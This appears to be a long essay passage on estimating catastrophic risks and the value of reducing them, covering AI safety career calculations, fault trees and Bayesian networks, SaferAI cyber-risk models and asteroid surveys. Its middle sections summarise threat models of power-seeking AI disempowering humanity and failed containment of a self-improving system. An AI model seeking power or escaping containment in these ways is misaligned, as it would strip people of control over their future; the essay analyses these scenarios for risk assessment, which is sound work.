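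In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley count only the interests of people alive now. They start with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next century, which are 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the combined risk is about 17% over the century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk stays constant. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, so each American has roughly a 1% chance of dying in one during the next decade, about ten times their chance of dying in a car accident.

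The 1% is a baseline that does not include the effect of any policy. Shulman and Thornley list measures to reduce it through recognisable mechanisms, such as better protective equipment, prototype vaccines for the most dangerous families of viruses, and forensic methods that could identify an engineered pathogen and so deter people from releasing one. They also say that their risk estimates need not be perfectly accurate, because it is often enough that the risks exceed some low value.

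The value that economists place on saving a life shows how small a reduction in risk can justify spending. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, uses the roughly $10 million per life that American policymakers apply, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 per person. At that rate, a programme costing $1,000 per citizen is worthwhile if it lowers each citizen's risk of dying by 1 in 10,000, or one hundredth of the 1% that Shulman and Thornley estimate. *How much is reducing catastrophic and extinction risk worth, assuming XPT forecasts?* applies their approach to the much lower forecasts from a 2022 tournament and still finds a case for high spending, provided that cost-effective ways to reduce the risk exist. That condition is hard to establish, since the government needs some reason to think that a given programme removes a hundredth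 of the risk.

### What one more career is worth

Effective altruists have applied the top-down method to careers as well as money, and some measure the results in microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe. Averting one saves 8,000 of today's 8 billion people in expectation. Saving that many lives at $5,000 each would cost $40 million.

The best-known calculation assumes that AI safety has 350 workers, that its ideal size is 100,000, and that a field of the ideal size would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. It also assumes diminishing returns, with the reduction growing as the logarithm of the workforce. The effect of one extra career is then:

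0.20 × ln(351/350) / ln(100,000) ≈ 0.000049, or about 49 microdooms

The logarithmic formula implicitly assumes that a field of 350 people has already lowered the risk by 0.20 × ln(350) / ln(100,000), or about ten percentage points. Nobody has measured such an effect. The formula also assumes that each doubling of the workforce lowers the risk by another 1.2 points, whether the field grows from one person to two or from 50,000 to 100,000.

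The answer also depends on the date of the headcount. A count from September 2025 found about 1,100 people working on AI safety, of whom roughly 600 did technical work. Replacing 350 with 1,100 in the formula lowers the value of an extra career to about 16 microdooms.

The same author tried two other models. If the workforce grows from 350 to 10,000 and the risk falls linearly by ten percentage points, each career averts about 10 microdooms. If the existing 350 people have together lowered the risk by ten points, and a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect, the average is 286 microdooms but the typical person averts 31. The author concluded that every model gives at least one microdoom per career. This agreement is weak evidence, because all three models assume a total reduction of ten or twenty percentage points. If the total were 0.1 points, the logarithmic model would give about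 a quarter of a microdoom per career for a workforce of 350.

In 2026 a first-year university student who was choosing a career built a calculator with more cautious inputs. By default, it assumes a 0.75% baseline risk of AI catastrophe and that each doubling of cumulative research removes 5% of the remaining risk. The student assumed that a new graduate would add the equivalent of 1.7 years of average research to a field total of about 15,000 years, and that 30% of this contribution would not have happened otherwise. Counting 90 billion present and future people, weighted by probability, the career came out as equivalent to donating $13.6 million to the best global health charities. At the calculator's figure of $4,000 per life saved, this is 3,400 lives, which implies a risk reduction of about 0.04 microdooms, less than a thousandth of the earlier figure of 49.

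The calculator's weakest input is the 5%, which comes from a comment on an internet forum. The student wrote that nobody has measured this quantity, and that the whole field's effect could be 0.03 or 3 percentage points depending almost entirely on it. The default baseline risk is only 0.75%, so a reduction of 3 points is impossible. That baseline was also a mistake. The student had attributed it to a group of forecasters, one of whom pointed out that their figure was 25%. Using 25% would multiply the result by 33, to about 1.3 microdooms.

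The student now endorses the calculator only as a demonstration of what a set of sceptical assumptions implies. It is useful for this because readers could see the inputs, and one reader caught the error. But the student also argued that rejecting the career requires holding many sceptical beliefs at once. This doesn't follow, because the estimate is a product and one factor close to zero is enough.

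### Four degrees of separation

The stranger in Thornley's alley example has no real chance of fixing God's coin. Thornley thinks an ordinary person's chance of averting an AI catastrophe is far higher, because each of us is at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies and can influence them through a short chain of people.

This is only part of a causal model, because it identifies a path but gives no strength for any link and leaves out the final step from a leader's decision to the risk. Suppose the path has four links, and that a better decision by the leader would lower the risk by one percentage point. If each person has a 10% chance of changing what the next one does, the expected reduction in risk is 0.1⁴ × 0.01, or one microdoom. With a 50% chance at each link it is about 600 microdooms, and with a 1% chance it is 0.0001 microdooms.

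The high end is implausible for the average person. Even with a 10% chance at each link, every American would have a 1-in-10,000 chance of changing a given presidential decision. We would then expect about 34,000 of some 340 million people to succeed, which is hard to believe of a single decision. Someone who spends a career on the problem, or who already knows the right official, could do much better than the average. But the number of links to the president is about the same for everyone, including people who want the opposite decision, so it is little help in predicting whose influence will prevail.

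Thornley's argument achieves its limited purpose. It gives a good reason to reject a probability as low as the stranger's, because ordinary people sometimes change the minds of people they know and leaders sometimes listen to advisers, whereas nobody has any reason to think that a stranger can control God's coin. However, the highest probability it leaves open is still several million times the lowest.

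### When the total and its sign are assumptions

The main objection to top-down estimates is that the estimator assumes the answer. If a field lowers the risk by ten percentage points, each member lowers it by some smaller amount, but dividing the ten points among them provides no evidence that the field lowers the risk by that much, or at all. Critics of the career estimates suggest that safety work could raise the risk. Researchers might make AI systems easier to sell and so speed up their development, give governments a false sense of security, or publicise dangerous ideas.

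Greaves and MacAskill estimate that $1 billion would avoid the catastrophe in 1% of the scenarios where it would otherwise occur. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper describes this as a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Both figures are probabilities of averting a catastrophe, so treating them as reductions in risk assumes that the spending has no chance of causing one. Their baseline risk is 0.1%, which means that 99.9% of futures are safe without the spending. If the spending caused a catastrophe in just 1 in 100,000 of those safe futures, almost all of the benefit would disappear.

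Assuming a low baseline risk, normally the cautious choice, makes it harder to defend the claim that the spending lowers the risk overall, because there are more safe futures it could ruin and fewer doomed ones it could save. With a 10% baseline, the benefit would disappear if the spending ruined about 1 in 900 of the safe futures.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be overly pessimistic to insist that AI safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire. This is plausible when the people doing the work have thought about how it might go wrong. Yet Greaves and MacAskill also imagine people in the Middle Ages who tried to improve the far future by spreading Christianity by force, and those people could have given reasons for their credence too. Greaves and MacAskill answer that people can only act on the considerations they are aware of. This is a fair defence of the medieval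 people's rationality, but it does not make their estimate of whether they would do good or harm any more accurate.

Defenders also reply that the estimate need only be right to within a few orders of magnitude. Millett and Snyder-Beattie offer their models for rough comparisons, and in some cases the gap between the options is large enough to tolerate errors of that size. On Greaves and MacAskill's most restrictive estimate of the future, which allows for 10¹⁴ more people, spending $1 billion on AI safety saves a billion lives in expectation, while spending it on bed nets saves 250,000. Even if the assumed effect were 4,000 times too large, the AI work would still be as good as the nets, at least for someone willing to act on probabilities this small.

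The margin disappears when the stakes are smaller. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, a reduction of 1 in 100,000 saves 80,000 lives, and the nets are better. Millett and Snyder-Beattie face the same difficulty when they discount future benefits at 1% to 5% a year. With the baseline from the survey, protection against extinction costs between $770 and $52,000 per year of life saved, which is below the $100,000 that rich countries consider reasonable for health care. With their other two baselines, it costs between $110,000 and $16 million. The decision then depends on which baseline is right, and they recommend more research on the risks before anyone spends large sums based on unreliable evidence.

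A large margin can also absorb some doubt about whether the work helps or harms. If the work has a 70% chance of helping and a 30% chance of doing equal harm, its expected benefit is 40% of what it would be if it were sure to help. At 51% and 49%, the expected benefit falls to 2%, which still leaves a margin of 80 out of the original 4,000. But nobody can judge finely enough to tell 51–49 from 49–51, and at 49–51 the same enormous stakes count against doing the work.

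## The view that the number should be computed from an explicit causal model

Someone who cannot tell whether their work has a 51% or a 49% chance of helping needs to know how it is supposed to help. Risk analysts in the nuclear and aviation industries start with the steps that lead from a fault to a disaster. They estimate the probability of each step and calculate the overall probability from those estimates. Many of the estimates may still be guesses, but they address smaller questions, and a critic can say which one is wrong.

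Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage AI risks, argue for doing the same with AI in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). Developers who sign a European code of practice are already asked to do this. Murray and colleagues think writing down the steps is useful even before anyone adds numbers. It can show that a path to harm depends on one ability of the AI system, so that a single safeguard would block it. It can also show that two abilities are dangerous together although each seems harmless alone.

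Numbers make mistakes easier to find. If an analyst predicts that AI will "significantly" increase the damage from cyber attacks, almost any outcome will fit. If she predicts a tenfold increase and the damage stays level, she knows something in her model is wrong. Nobody can check a probability of extinction this way, but people can check some earlier steps in the model, such as whether a regulator adopts a new safety test.

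### Fault trees, event trees and influence diagrams

The standard tools are easiest to follow with one example. Suppose a laboratory studies a dangerous virus, and we want the probability that the virus escapes this year and causes a pandemic. All the numbers in this example are invented.

A fault tree starts from the unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. The causes meet at gates. At an AND gate, every cause must occur, and at an OR gate, one is enough. Here the virus can escape in two ways:

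- A worker catches it (2%) and the health check misses the infection (10%). If the two are independent, the probability is 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.2%.
- The air filter fails (5%) and so does the alarm that should seal the room (4%). If these are independent, the probability is 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.2%.

An OR gate joins the two routes. The probability of escape is the sum of the two routes' probabilities minus the chance that both happen, which is tiny here, so the virus escapes in about 0.4% of years.

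An event tree runs forwards from a starting event to its possible consequences. Suppose local officials contain 90% of escapes, and a fifth of the rest spread worldwide.

| What follows the escape | Probability given an escape | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|
| Officials contain it | 90% | 0.36% |
| It causes a regional outbreak | 10% × 80% = 8% | 0.032% |
| It causes a pandemic | 10% × 20% = 2% | 0.008% |

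Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, trace the large-scale use of both trees to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the probability of a catastrophic failure in a nuclear plant.

Neither tree includes decisions, but an influence diagram does. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) describes it as a network of chance events and decision nodes, which are variables whose values somebody chooses. In the example, the laboratory could decide to test every worker twice. If that halves the chance of missing an infection, from 10% to 5%, the probability of the first route falls to 0.1% and the probability of an escape falls to about 0.3%. The annual risk of a pandemic then falls from 0.008% to 0.006%, a reduction of about 1 in 50,000.

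The top-down estimates assumed a number of this kind, whereas here it is calculated. A sceptic can ask for evidence that a second test catches half of the infections the first one missed. The diagram also shows that a health check could at most halve the risk, because even a perfect one would leave the filter route open.

### When the steps depend on each other

The fault tree treated the failures of the filter and the alarm as independent, but they probably are not, because a laboratory that neglects one piece of equipment is likely to neglect the other. Suppose one laboratory in ten has poor maintenance.

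| Maintenance | Share of laboratories | Filter fails | Alarm fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Poor | 10% | 32% | 31% | 9.92% |
| All laboratories | 100% | 5% | 4% | 1.01% |

The averages of 5% and 4% are the same as before, but both devices now fail together in 1.01% of years instead of 0.2%. Ignoring the dependence made this route look five times safer than it is. It also made the second health check look attractive, although the check lowers the chance of an escape by only 0.1 percentage points, while good maintenance everywhere would lower it by almost a full point.

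At an OR gate, dependence lowers the answer instead of raising it. The chance that at least one of the two devices fails is 8.8% if they are independent and 8.0% with the dependence in the table.

A Bayesian network can represent such dependence. It records the probability of each variable given the variables that directly influence it, so arrows would run from maintenance to both the filter and the alarm. The network also shows how evidence should change the estimates. If an inspector finds the alarm broken, the chance that maintenance is poor rises from 10% to about 78%, and the chance that the filter fails rises from 5% to about 25%. If she instead disconnects the alarm, the chance that the filter fails stays at 5%, provided that the arrows represent causes. Galles and Pearl used the sprinkler to draw the same distinction between observing a variable and setting it.

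Most current models of AI risk assume that their parameters are independent, and Jackson and colleagues write that this assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modeling these relationships is difficult because there are so many to estimate. Five parameters form ten pairs and ten form 45, and an analyst may know so little about the relationships that including them makes the model worse.

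The last tool, Monte Carlo simulation, is for handling uncertainty about the inputs. In the event tree, the chance of failed containment was 10% and the chance of worldwide spread after that was 20%, but nobody would know either figure exactly. A Monte Carlo simulation draws a value for each input from a range of plausible values, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times.

In a simplified version, the first input is equally likely to be 1% or 19%, and the second is equally likely to be 2% or 38%, so the averages are still 10% and 20%. The four possible combinations give an escape a 0.02%, 0.38%, 0.38% or 7.22% chance of becoming a pandemic. The average is 2%, as before, but nearly all of the expected harm comes from the highest one. If viruses that are hard to contain are also the ones that spread widely, only the lowest and highest combinations can occur, and the average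 rises to 3.62%.

### Six premises about power-seeking AI

The best-known calculation of this kind for AI is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimates the probability that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity by 2070. The systems he considers make plans, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. He assigns each premise in his argument a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

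| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that would | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
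| This grows until almost all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The arithmetic is correct. Multiplying the probabilities is legitimate even though the premises are far from independent, because each probability is conditional on the premises before it. Estimating these conditional probabilities is hard, since the estimator has to imagine learning that the first four premises are true before judging the fifth. Carlsmith warns that people may do this badly, and that the number of premises may itself bias the answer.

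He gives reasons for each figure, so a reader who thinks 5% is absurd can look for the premise she disagrees with. He gives the third premise only 40%, partly because he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release. He gives the fourth 65% because developers differ in how careful they are, and he expects the less responsible ones to put pressure on the rest. He gives the fifth 40% because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, still falls far short of ending human control.

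The total is much less stable than the layout makes it look. When Carlsmith used low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. The three-premise version is a weak check on the total because he deliberately kept his probabilities consistent across the versions.

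In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing this gives no new probabilities for the individual premises. Small increases would have been enough. Raising the first five to 74%, 91%, 46%, 74% and 46% brings the product to 10%, and none of these increases alone would look like a change of mind.

Carlsmith says that he is not considering what anyone could do to lower the risk. His figure is a baseline, so a reader has to add the effect of any intervention. If a research programme made safe systems easier to build and so cut the probability of the third premise from 40% to 36%, the product would fall from 5.1% to 4.6%, a reduction of half a percentage point.

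That answer assumes the probabilities of the other five premises stay the same. If the same research leads companies to release systems they would otherwise have held back, the probability of the fourth premise might rise. A rise to about 72% would cancel the benefit, and a rise to 75% would bring the total risk to 5.3%, higher than before the programme began. The table cannot be used to predict which of these will happen, because it lists conditions for a catastrophe but does not show how companies respond to safety research.

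Cutting the probability of the fifth premise from 40% to 36% gives the same result, but it would take quite different work, such as preparing governments to stop an AI system that is already causing damage, and could have different side effects. Six probabilities are enough for a baseline, but to evaluate a programme we also need to know which of them it would change.

### Models that include interventions

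Barrett and Baum built their model around that question five years earlier. Their model concerns an AI system that improves itself until it is far more intelligent than humans. In their fault tree, such a system causes a catastrophe only if it gains enough power to dominate the world and then acts unsafely. It gains that power only if a superintelligence of this kind is possible, someone builds the initial system, and attempts to contain it fail. It acts unsafely only if people fail to make its goals safe, the system does not make them safe itself, and nothing deters it.

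They then add five interventions: having boards review risky research, supporting safety research, enhancing human abilities, building restrictions into the AI, and using some AI systems to restrain others. Each intervention has arrows to the events it might influence. Supporting safety research has 30 arrows, because it may work well against one kind of failure and badly against another.

An action can also raise the risk through one arrow and lower it through another. Barrett and Baum report an argument that building the first self-improving system early would make its progress slower and easier to contain, but would leave less time to make its goals safe. Suppose a delay raises the chance that containment fails from 50% to 60% and lowers the chance of unsafe goals from 60% to 50%. The product is 30% either way, so the delay doesn't change the risk. An analyst who had drawn only the arrow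 from delay to safer goals would have concluded that the delay reduced it.

Some of the gates are undecided too. Developers could take safety measures before they switch the system on and further measures while it improves itself. Barrett and Baum do not know whether a catastrophe would require both sets of measures to fail or only one, so they mark these gates "AND/OR?" and suggest that an analyst could assign a probability to each possibility. If the chances of failure are 30% and 40% and the failures are independent, an AND gate gives 12% and an OR gate gives 58%. Halving the first chance lowers the result by six percentage points with an AND gate and nine with an OR gate.

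Barrett and Baum include interventions in their model but assign no probabilities, because they think estimating them rigorously would take a great deal more research. Carlsmith estimates probabilities but leaves out interventions, so a donor cannot use either model to work out how much risk her money would remove.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways humanity could survive. Technical barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might be able to detect and disable the systems whose goals would. A catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the probability of catastrophe is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has only a 10% chance, it is 0.9⁴,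 or about 66%.

This arrangement makes it clear which story each intervention affects. Work on detecting dangerous systems belongs to the fourth story, and raising that story's chance from 50% to 55% would lower the risk from 6.3% to 5.6%. But leaving out a story can change the result substantially, since adding a fifth with a 50% chance would halve the estimated risk. A published reply proposes revised causal pathways, which a critic could hardly do if the original estimate were only a single number.

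The most complete model of an intervention is about preparing for a global food shortage. A nuclear war or a large volcanic eruption could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world for years. In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger and colleagues (2022) use Monte Carlo models to estimate the value of preparing foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms. They took the inputs for one version partly from a survey of researchers and the inputs for another from a member of the team. They then compared the results with spending on AI safety.

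In a simplified version with invented numbers, the chance of such a disaster is 5%, the chance that the resulting famine permanently damages civilisation is 10%, and preparation cuts the second chance by a tenth, to 9%. The overall risk of permanent damage then falls from 0.50% to 0.45%. Researchers can test part of the mechanism by growing the foods in poor light and measuring the cost, but they cannot test whether a famine would permanently damage civilisation, so that input is as much a matter of judgement as anything in Carlsmith's table.

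The warning about the other premises also applies here. If leaders fear nuclear war slightly less because they know their populations could still eat, the chance of the disaster might rise from 5% to 5.5%. The risk with preparation would then be 0.495%, and nine-tenths of the benefit would be lost.

### Models of cyber attacks

SaferAI chose cyber attacks for its first full set of models because attacks are common and leave some data. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to governments stealing secrets. In each, the expected annual loss is the product of four factors:

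attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 groups each make five attempts a year, 10% of the attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in losses. The expected loss is $50 million a year. If AI raises each of these four factors by only a fifth, the expected loss more than doubles to $104 million.

The team first estimated each factor for a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help, using crime statistics, case studies and expert review. It then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had AI systems able to solve increasingly difficult security puzzles. The chance of success is itself a product of probabilities, one for each stage, because the team assumed that an attack succeeds only if every stage does. Each probability is conditional on the stage before, which allows for some of the dependence between stages. Finally,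 the team used a Monte Carlo simulation to combine the estimates and the estimators' reported uncertainty.

Human estimates took a lot of work to collect. The team approached 43 security experts, and nine agreed to take part. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies, a full set required 50 estimates from each expert in each of two rounds, with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, the team used an AI model to simulate five different experts, and a human expert reviewed its answers.

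Where both groups gave estimates, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Small gaps compound when estimates are multiplied together, and in some cases the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated one. The agreement on probabilities is encouraging, but we can't tell from it which group was right about the quantities or the total risk.

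Estimated losses were higher with AI as capable as the best systems in October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. The largest increase was in amateur email fraud. No single factor drove the increases across the scenarios.

In the other two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the losses. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also found that the reduction was partly an artifact of how the losses were estimated. The estimates without AI included a small chance of very large losses, which the simulated experts often left out by giving narrower ranges. Suppose the loss without AI has a two-thirds chance of being $1 million and a one-third chance of being $10 million, which averages $4 million. An estimator who says the loss with AI will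 be close to $2 million has doubled the typical loss but halved the average. The team could diagnose the problem because it had written down every input. It advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

These models in effect include an intervention, because they compare losses with and without AI. The difference is roughly what society would gain if attackers had no useful AI. A real safeguard would achieve less, and the models would need further steps to estimate how much less.

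Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, compare SaferAI's scenarios with a proposal to use a Bayesian network of the whole system, including its defences. The network would estimate the probability that an AI-enabled threat crosses a set limit, at which point a company might have to pause a release. It can represent more of the dependence between variables than the scenarios can, but a standard Bayesian network cannot contain loops, and attackers and defenders constantly react to each other. The number of probabilities needed also grows quickly as variables gain more causes. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten needs 1,024.

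They conclude that the field should expect to use several models, because different questions call for different designs. Two models may disagree about the size of a risk and still agree that one safeguard is better than another. That would be enough for a donor choosing between two AI safety projects, but not for one choosing between AI safety and malaria nets, who needs to know how large the effect is.

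Jackson and colleagues also point out that models covering only some scenarios may give a lower bound on the risk. They do not give a lower bound on the risk reduction, because if a safeguard blocks a path in the model and attackers switch to one outside it, the model will exaggerate the benefit.

### From a disaster to an existential catastrophe

A loss of $100 million is far less severe than the end of humanity, and even a disaster that kills billions might leave enough people to recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) requires a separate argument for each stage. It distinguishes extinction from a permanent collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, both of which people could survive. The models differ in which of these outcomes they cover.

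| | Outcome | Estimate | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | Permanent disempowerment by AI | About 5%, later above 10% | None |
| Barrett and Baum | A major global catastrophe, such as extinction | None | Five, without sizes |
| Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne | AI destroys humanity | Rough probabilities | Responses suited to each story |
| Denkenberger and colleagues | Lasting damage after a food disaster | Benefit per dollar | Resilient foods and AI safety |
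| Murray and colleagues | Losses from cyber attacks | Dollars per year | AI compared with no AI |
| Sienicki and Sienicki | Extinction, collapse or disempowerment | None | Discussed, without sizes |

People sometimes quote figures such as Carlsmith's as the probability of extinction. His figure includes futures in which people survive without control, so his argument implies a lower probability of extinction.

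Sienicki and Sienicki connect the stages with an identity. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused by AI, E any of the three permanent outcomes, and Q the probability of avoiding all three if C happens. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

The last term covers a gradual loss of control without any disaster. The identity follows from the rules of probability, regardless of what causes what, and they do not put numbers into it. They are right that this makes it accounting rather than an estimate. It is still useful because it exposes a mistake that is easy to make about interventions.

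Suppose P(C) is 10%, Q is 90% and the last term is 1%. The total risk is then 0.10 × 0.10 + 0.01 = 2%. If a new safeguard halves the probability of catastrophe to 5% and Q stays at 90%, the total risk falls to 1.5%. But a safeguard is likely to prevent the milder catastrophes first, from which humanity would have recovered anyway. If only 0.2 of the five percentage points it prevents would have led to a permanent loss, Q for the remaining catastrophes falls to 84% and the total risk falls to 1.8%, a reduction of 0.2 percentage points instead of 0.5.

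## Asteroid detection, where the mechanism is known

Asteroid risk is easier to estimate than the risk from famine or AI, because astronomers can count asteroids, calculate their orbits and test ways to deflect one. Nobody has measured how likely a famine is to end civilisation, or how AI companies would respond to better safety research. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a probability for asteroid impact but reject one for AI, and Greaves and MacAskill call asteroid detection the most scientifically robust of their examples. The causal model is also short. A survey finds an asteroid on course for Earth, somebody deflects it or prepares for the impact, and fewer people die.

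### From small impacts to large ones

Small asteroids hit the atmosphere often enough for people to count the flashes, but large ones hit too rarely for anyone to measure their frequency by waiting. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that researchers extrapolate instead, working out how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises and extending that relationship to asteroids of sizes that nobody has seen hit.

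Extrapolating from the numbers of smaller asteroids alone can badly underestimate the number of large ones. In its simplest model, *NEOMOD 3* (Nesvorný, Vokrouhlický and colleagues, 2024) estimates that there are 6.5 million near-Earth objects wider than 10 metres, 30,000 wider than 100 metres and 780 wider than a kilometre. The number falls by a factor of about 220 between 10 and 100 metres. Someone who assumed the same fall between 100 metres and a kilometre would expect only 140 objects wider than a kilometre, less than a fifth of the estimate. Astronomers avoid this mistake by searching for the large ones with telescopes. They then multiply the number of asteroids by the chance that each one hits Earth.

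*Placing the Near-Earth Object Impact Probability in Context* (Nugent, Andersen and colleagues, 2025) simulated five million objects with realistic orbits for 150 years each. Three hit Earth, a chance of 4 in a billion per object per year. With about 22,800 real objects wider than 140 metres, we should expect one impact every 11,000 years. This estimate relies on only three simulated impacts. Two would have changed it to 17,000 years, and four to 8,000. The four most recent estimates the paper lists range from one impact in 11,000 years to one in 100,000.

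Small impacts are still a useful check, because the same models also predict how often small objects should hit. *Debiased orbit and absolute-magnitude distributions for near-Earth objects* (2018) reports good overall agreement with other estimates, but a possibly significant discrepancy for objects the size of those that exploded over Tunguska in 1908 and Chelyabinsk in 2013. Astronomers can also check predictions for single objects. According to ESA's *Newsletter January 2026* (2026), astronomers discovered four small objects in 2024 and tracked them until impact.

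### How many large asteroids are left

Astronomers estimate how many asteroids they have missed by checking how often they find the same ones again. If 95 of every 100 large asteroids that a telescope picks up are already in the catalogue, the catalogue is probably about 95% complete. This estimate is too high if some asteroids are hard for every telescope to see. Harris and Chodas (2021), in *The population of near-earth asteroids revisited and updated*, therefore also used simulated surveys, and found no significant differences when they analysed four real surveys separately.

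Another method is to add fake asteroids to a survey, as Heinze and colleagues (2021) did in *NEO Population, Velocity Bias, and Impact Risk from an ATLAS Analysis*. If the survey detects one in four fakes of a certain kind, each real detection of that kind represents about four asteroids.

NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* reports 874 known asteroids wider than a kilometre and an estimated 50 left to find, so the survey is about 95% complete. Earlier estimates were much less accurate. When astronomers knew of only 322 large asteroids, they cut their estimate of the total from 2,000 to between 500 and 1,000, according to NASA JPL's *Asteroid population count slashed*. Harris and Chodas later found that rounding brightness values had shifted the boundaries between their size classes. Correcting this error reduced the estimated number still undiscovered from 100 to under 40, according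 to Behind the Black's *Astronomers reduce estimate of still undiscovered dangerous asteroids*.

Estimating size remains a problem because most telescopes measure brightness, and a small pale asteroid can look as bright as a large dark one. Nesvorný and colleagues' final estimate of the total is 830 ± 60, and its central value is lower than the number NASA says it has already found. *Parameter resolution of near-Earth asteroids using LISA* (2026) cites a figure of 88% for the share of large asteroids already found, which would leave about 120 undiscovered instead of 50.

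### The size that threatens everyone

In *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?*, Newberry (2021) follows NASA in treating one kilometre as the minimum width of an asteroid that could cause a global catastrophe. NASA estimated in 1992 that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres wide could kill a quarter of the world's population. Much of the danger comes from dust, which could block enough sunlight to stop plants growing.

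This part of the model is much weaker than the astronomy. Nugent and colleagues write that researchers have little data for testing models of global effects, so they rely on past impacts, volcanic eruptions and nuclear weapons tests. The risk of human extinction is even more uncertain. An object about 10 kilometres wide probably killed the dinosaurs, but humans live in many different environments and have technology that might help them survive. Newberry assumes that an impact of that size has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction, though he says there is no scientific consensus on this.

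### The remaining risk

The remaining risk is the product of the impact rate, the share of asteroids still undiscovered, and the probability that an impact would cause a catastrophe. The calculation excludes known asteroids because, as Nugent and colleagues note, none has a meaningful chance of hitting Earth. The table uses 1.5 in a billion per year as the chance that a single asteroid hits, a value that *NEOMOD* (2023) attributes to Harris and Chodas.

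| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Impacts by asteroids wider than 1 km | 924 × 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ × 100 years | 1 in 7,200 per century |
| Share undiscovered | 50 / 924 | 5.4% |
| Chance of global catastrophe given impact | Assumed | About 1 |
| Remaining risk of global catastrophe | Product of the three | 1 in 133,000 per century |

Toby Ord estimates the same risk at 1 in 120,000, according to Newberry. The agreement is reassuring, although both figures draw on much the same surveys. Using 120 undiscovered asteroids and Nugent and colleagues' figure of 4 in a billion would raise the answer sixfold, to about 1 in 21,000. This range is small compared with the spread of estimates for AI.

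For extinction, Greaves and MacAskill use Ord's figure of 1 in 150 million for the remaining chance of a 10-kilometre impact this century. Multiplying by Newberry's 1% gives 1 in 15 billion. Most of the uncertainty in this result comes from the 1%. These figures exclude comets, which Newberry thinks pose about as large a risk of global catastrophe as the remaining asteroids. Comets are also harder to track because they spend so little time near the Sun.

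### A lower estimate and an averted impact

The survey lowered the estimated chance of a large impact this century from about 1 in 7,200 to 1 in 133,000, but an asteroid on course for Earth would have stayed on course whether or not anyone saw it. The B612 Foundation's *A Look at the 2017 Updated Report* describes the goal of a similar survey, for smaller objects, as eliminating 90% of the "uncharacterized risk". That is a reasonable goal for a survey, but it is different from averting a catastrophe.

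The survey can avert a catastrophe only if it finds an asteroid on course to hit Earth and people then act on the finding. Before the survey began, it had roughly a 1-in-7,600 chance of finding a large asteroid that would hit this century. If finding it gave people a 5% chance of preventing the catastrophe, the survey reduced the risk by about 1 in 150,000, which is a twentieth of the fall in the estimated risk.

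The survey found nothing on course to hit Earth, so it has not yet averted a large impact. It could still have been worth the money, just as fire insurance can be worth buying for a house that never burns down. *Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) approaches this kind of question with the expected value of perfect information, a standard tool of decision analysis that measures how much better people could choose if they knew the answer to an uncertain question. If nobody would act on the discovery of an incoming asteroid, the survey could still lower our estimate of the risk, but it would save no lives.

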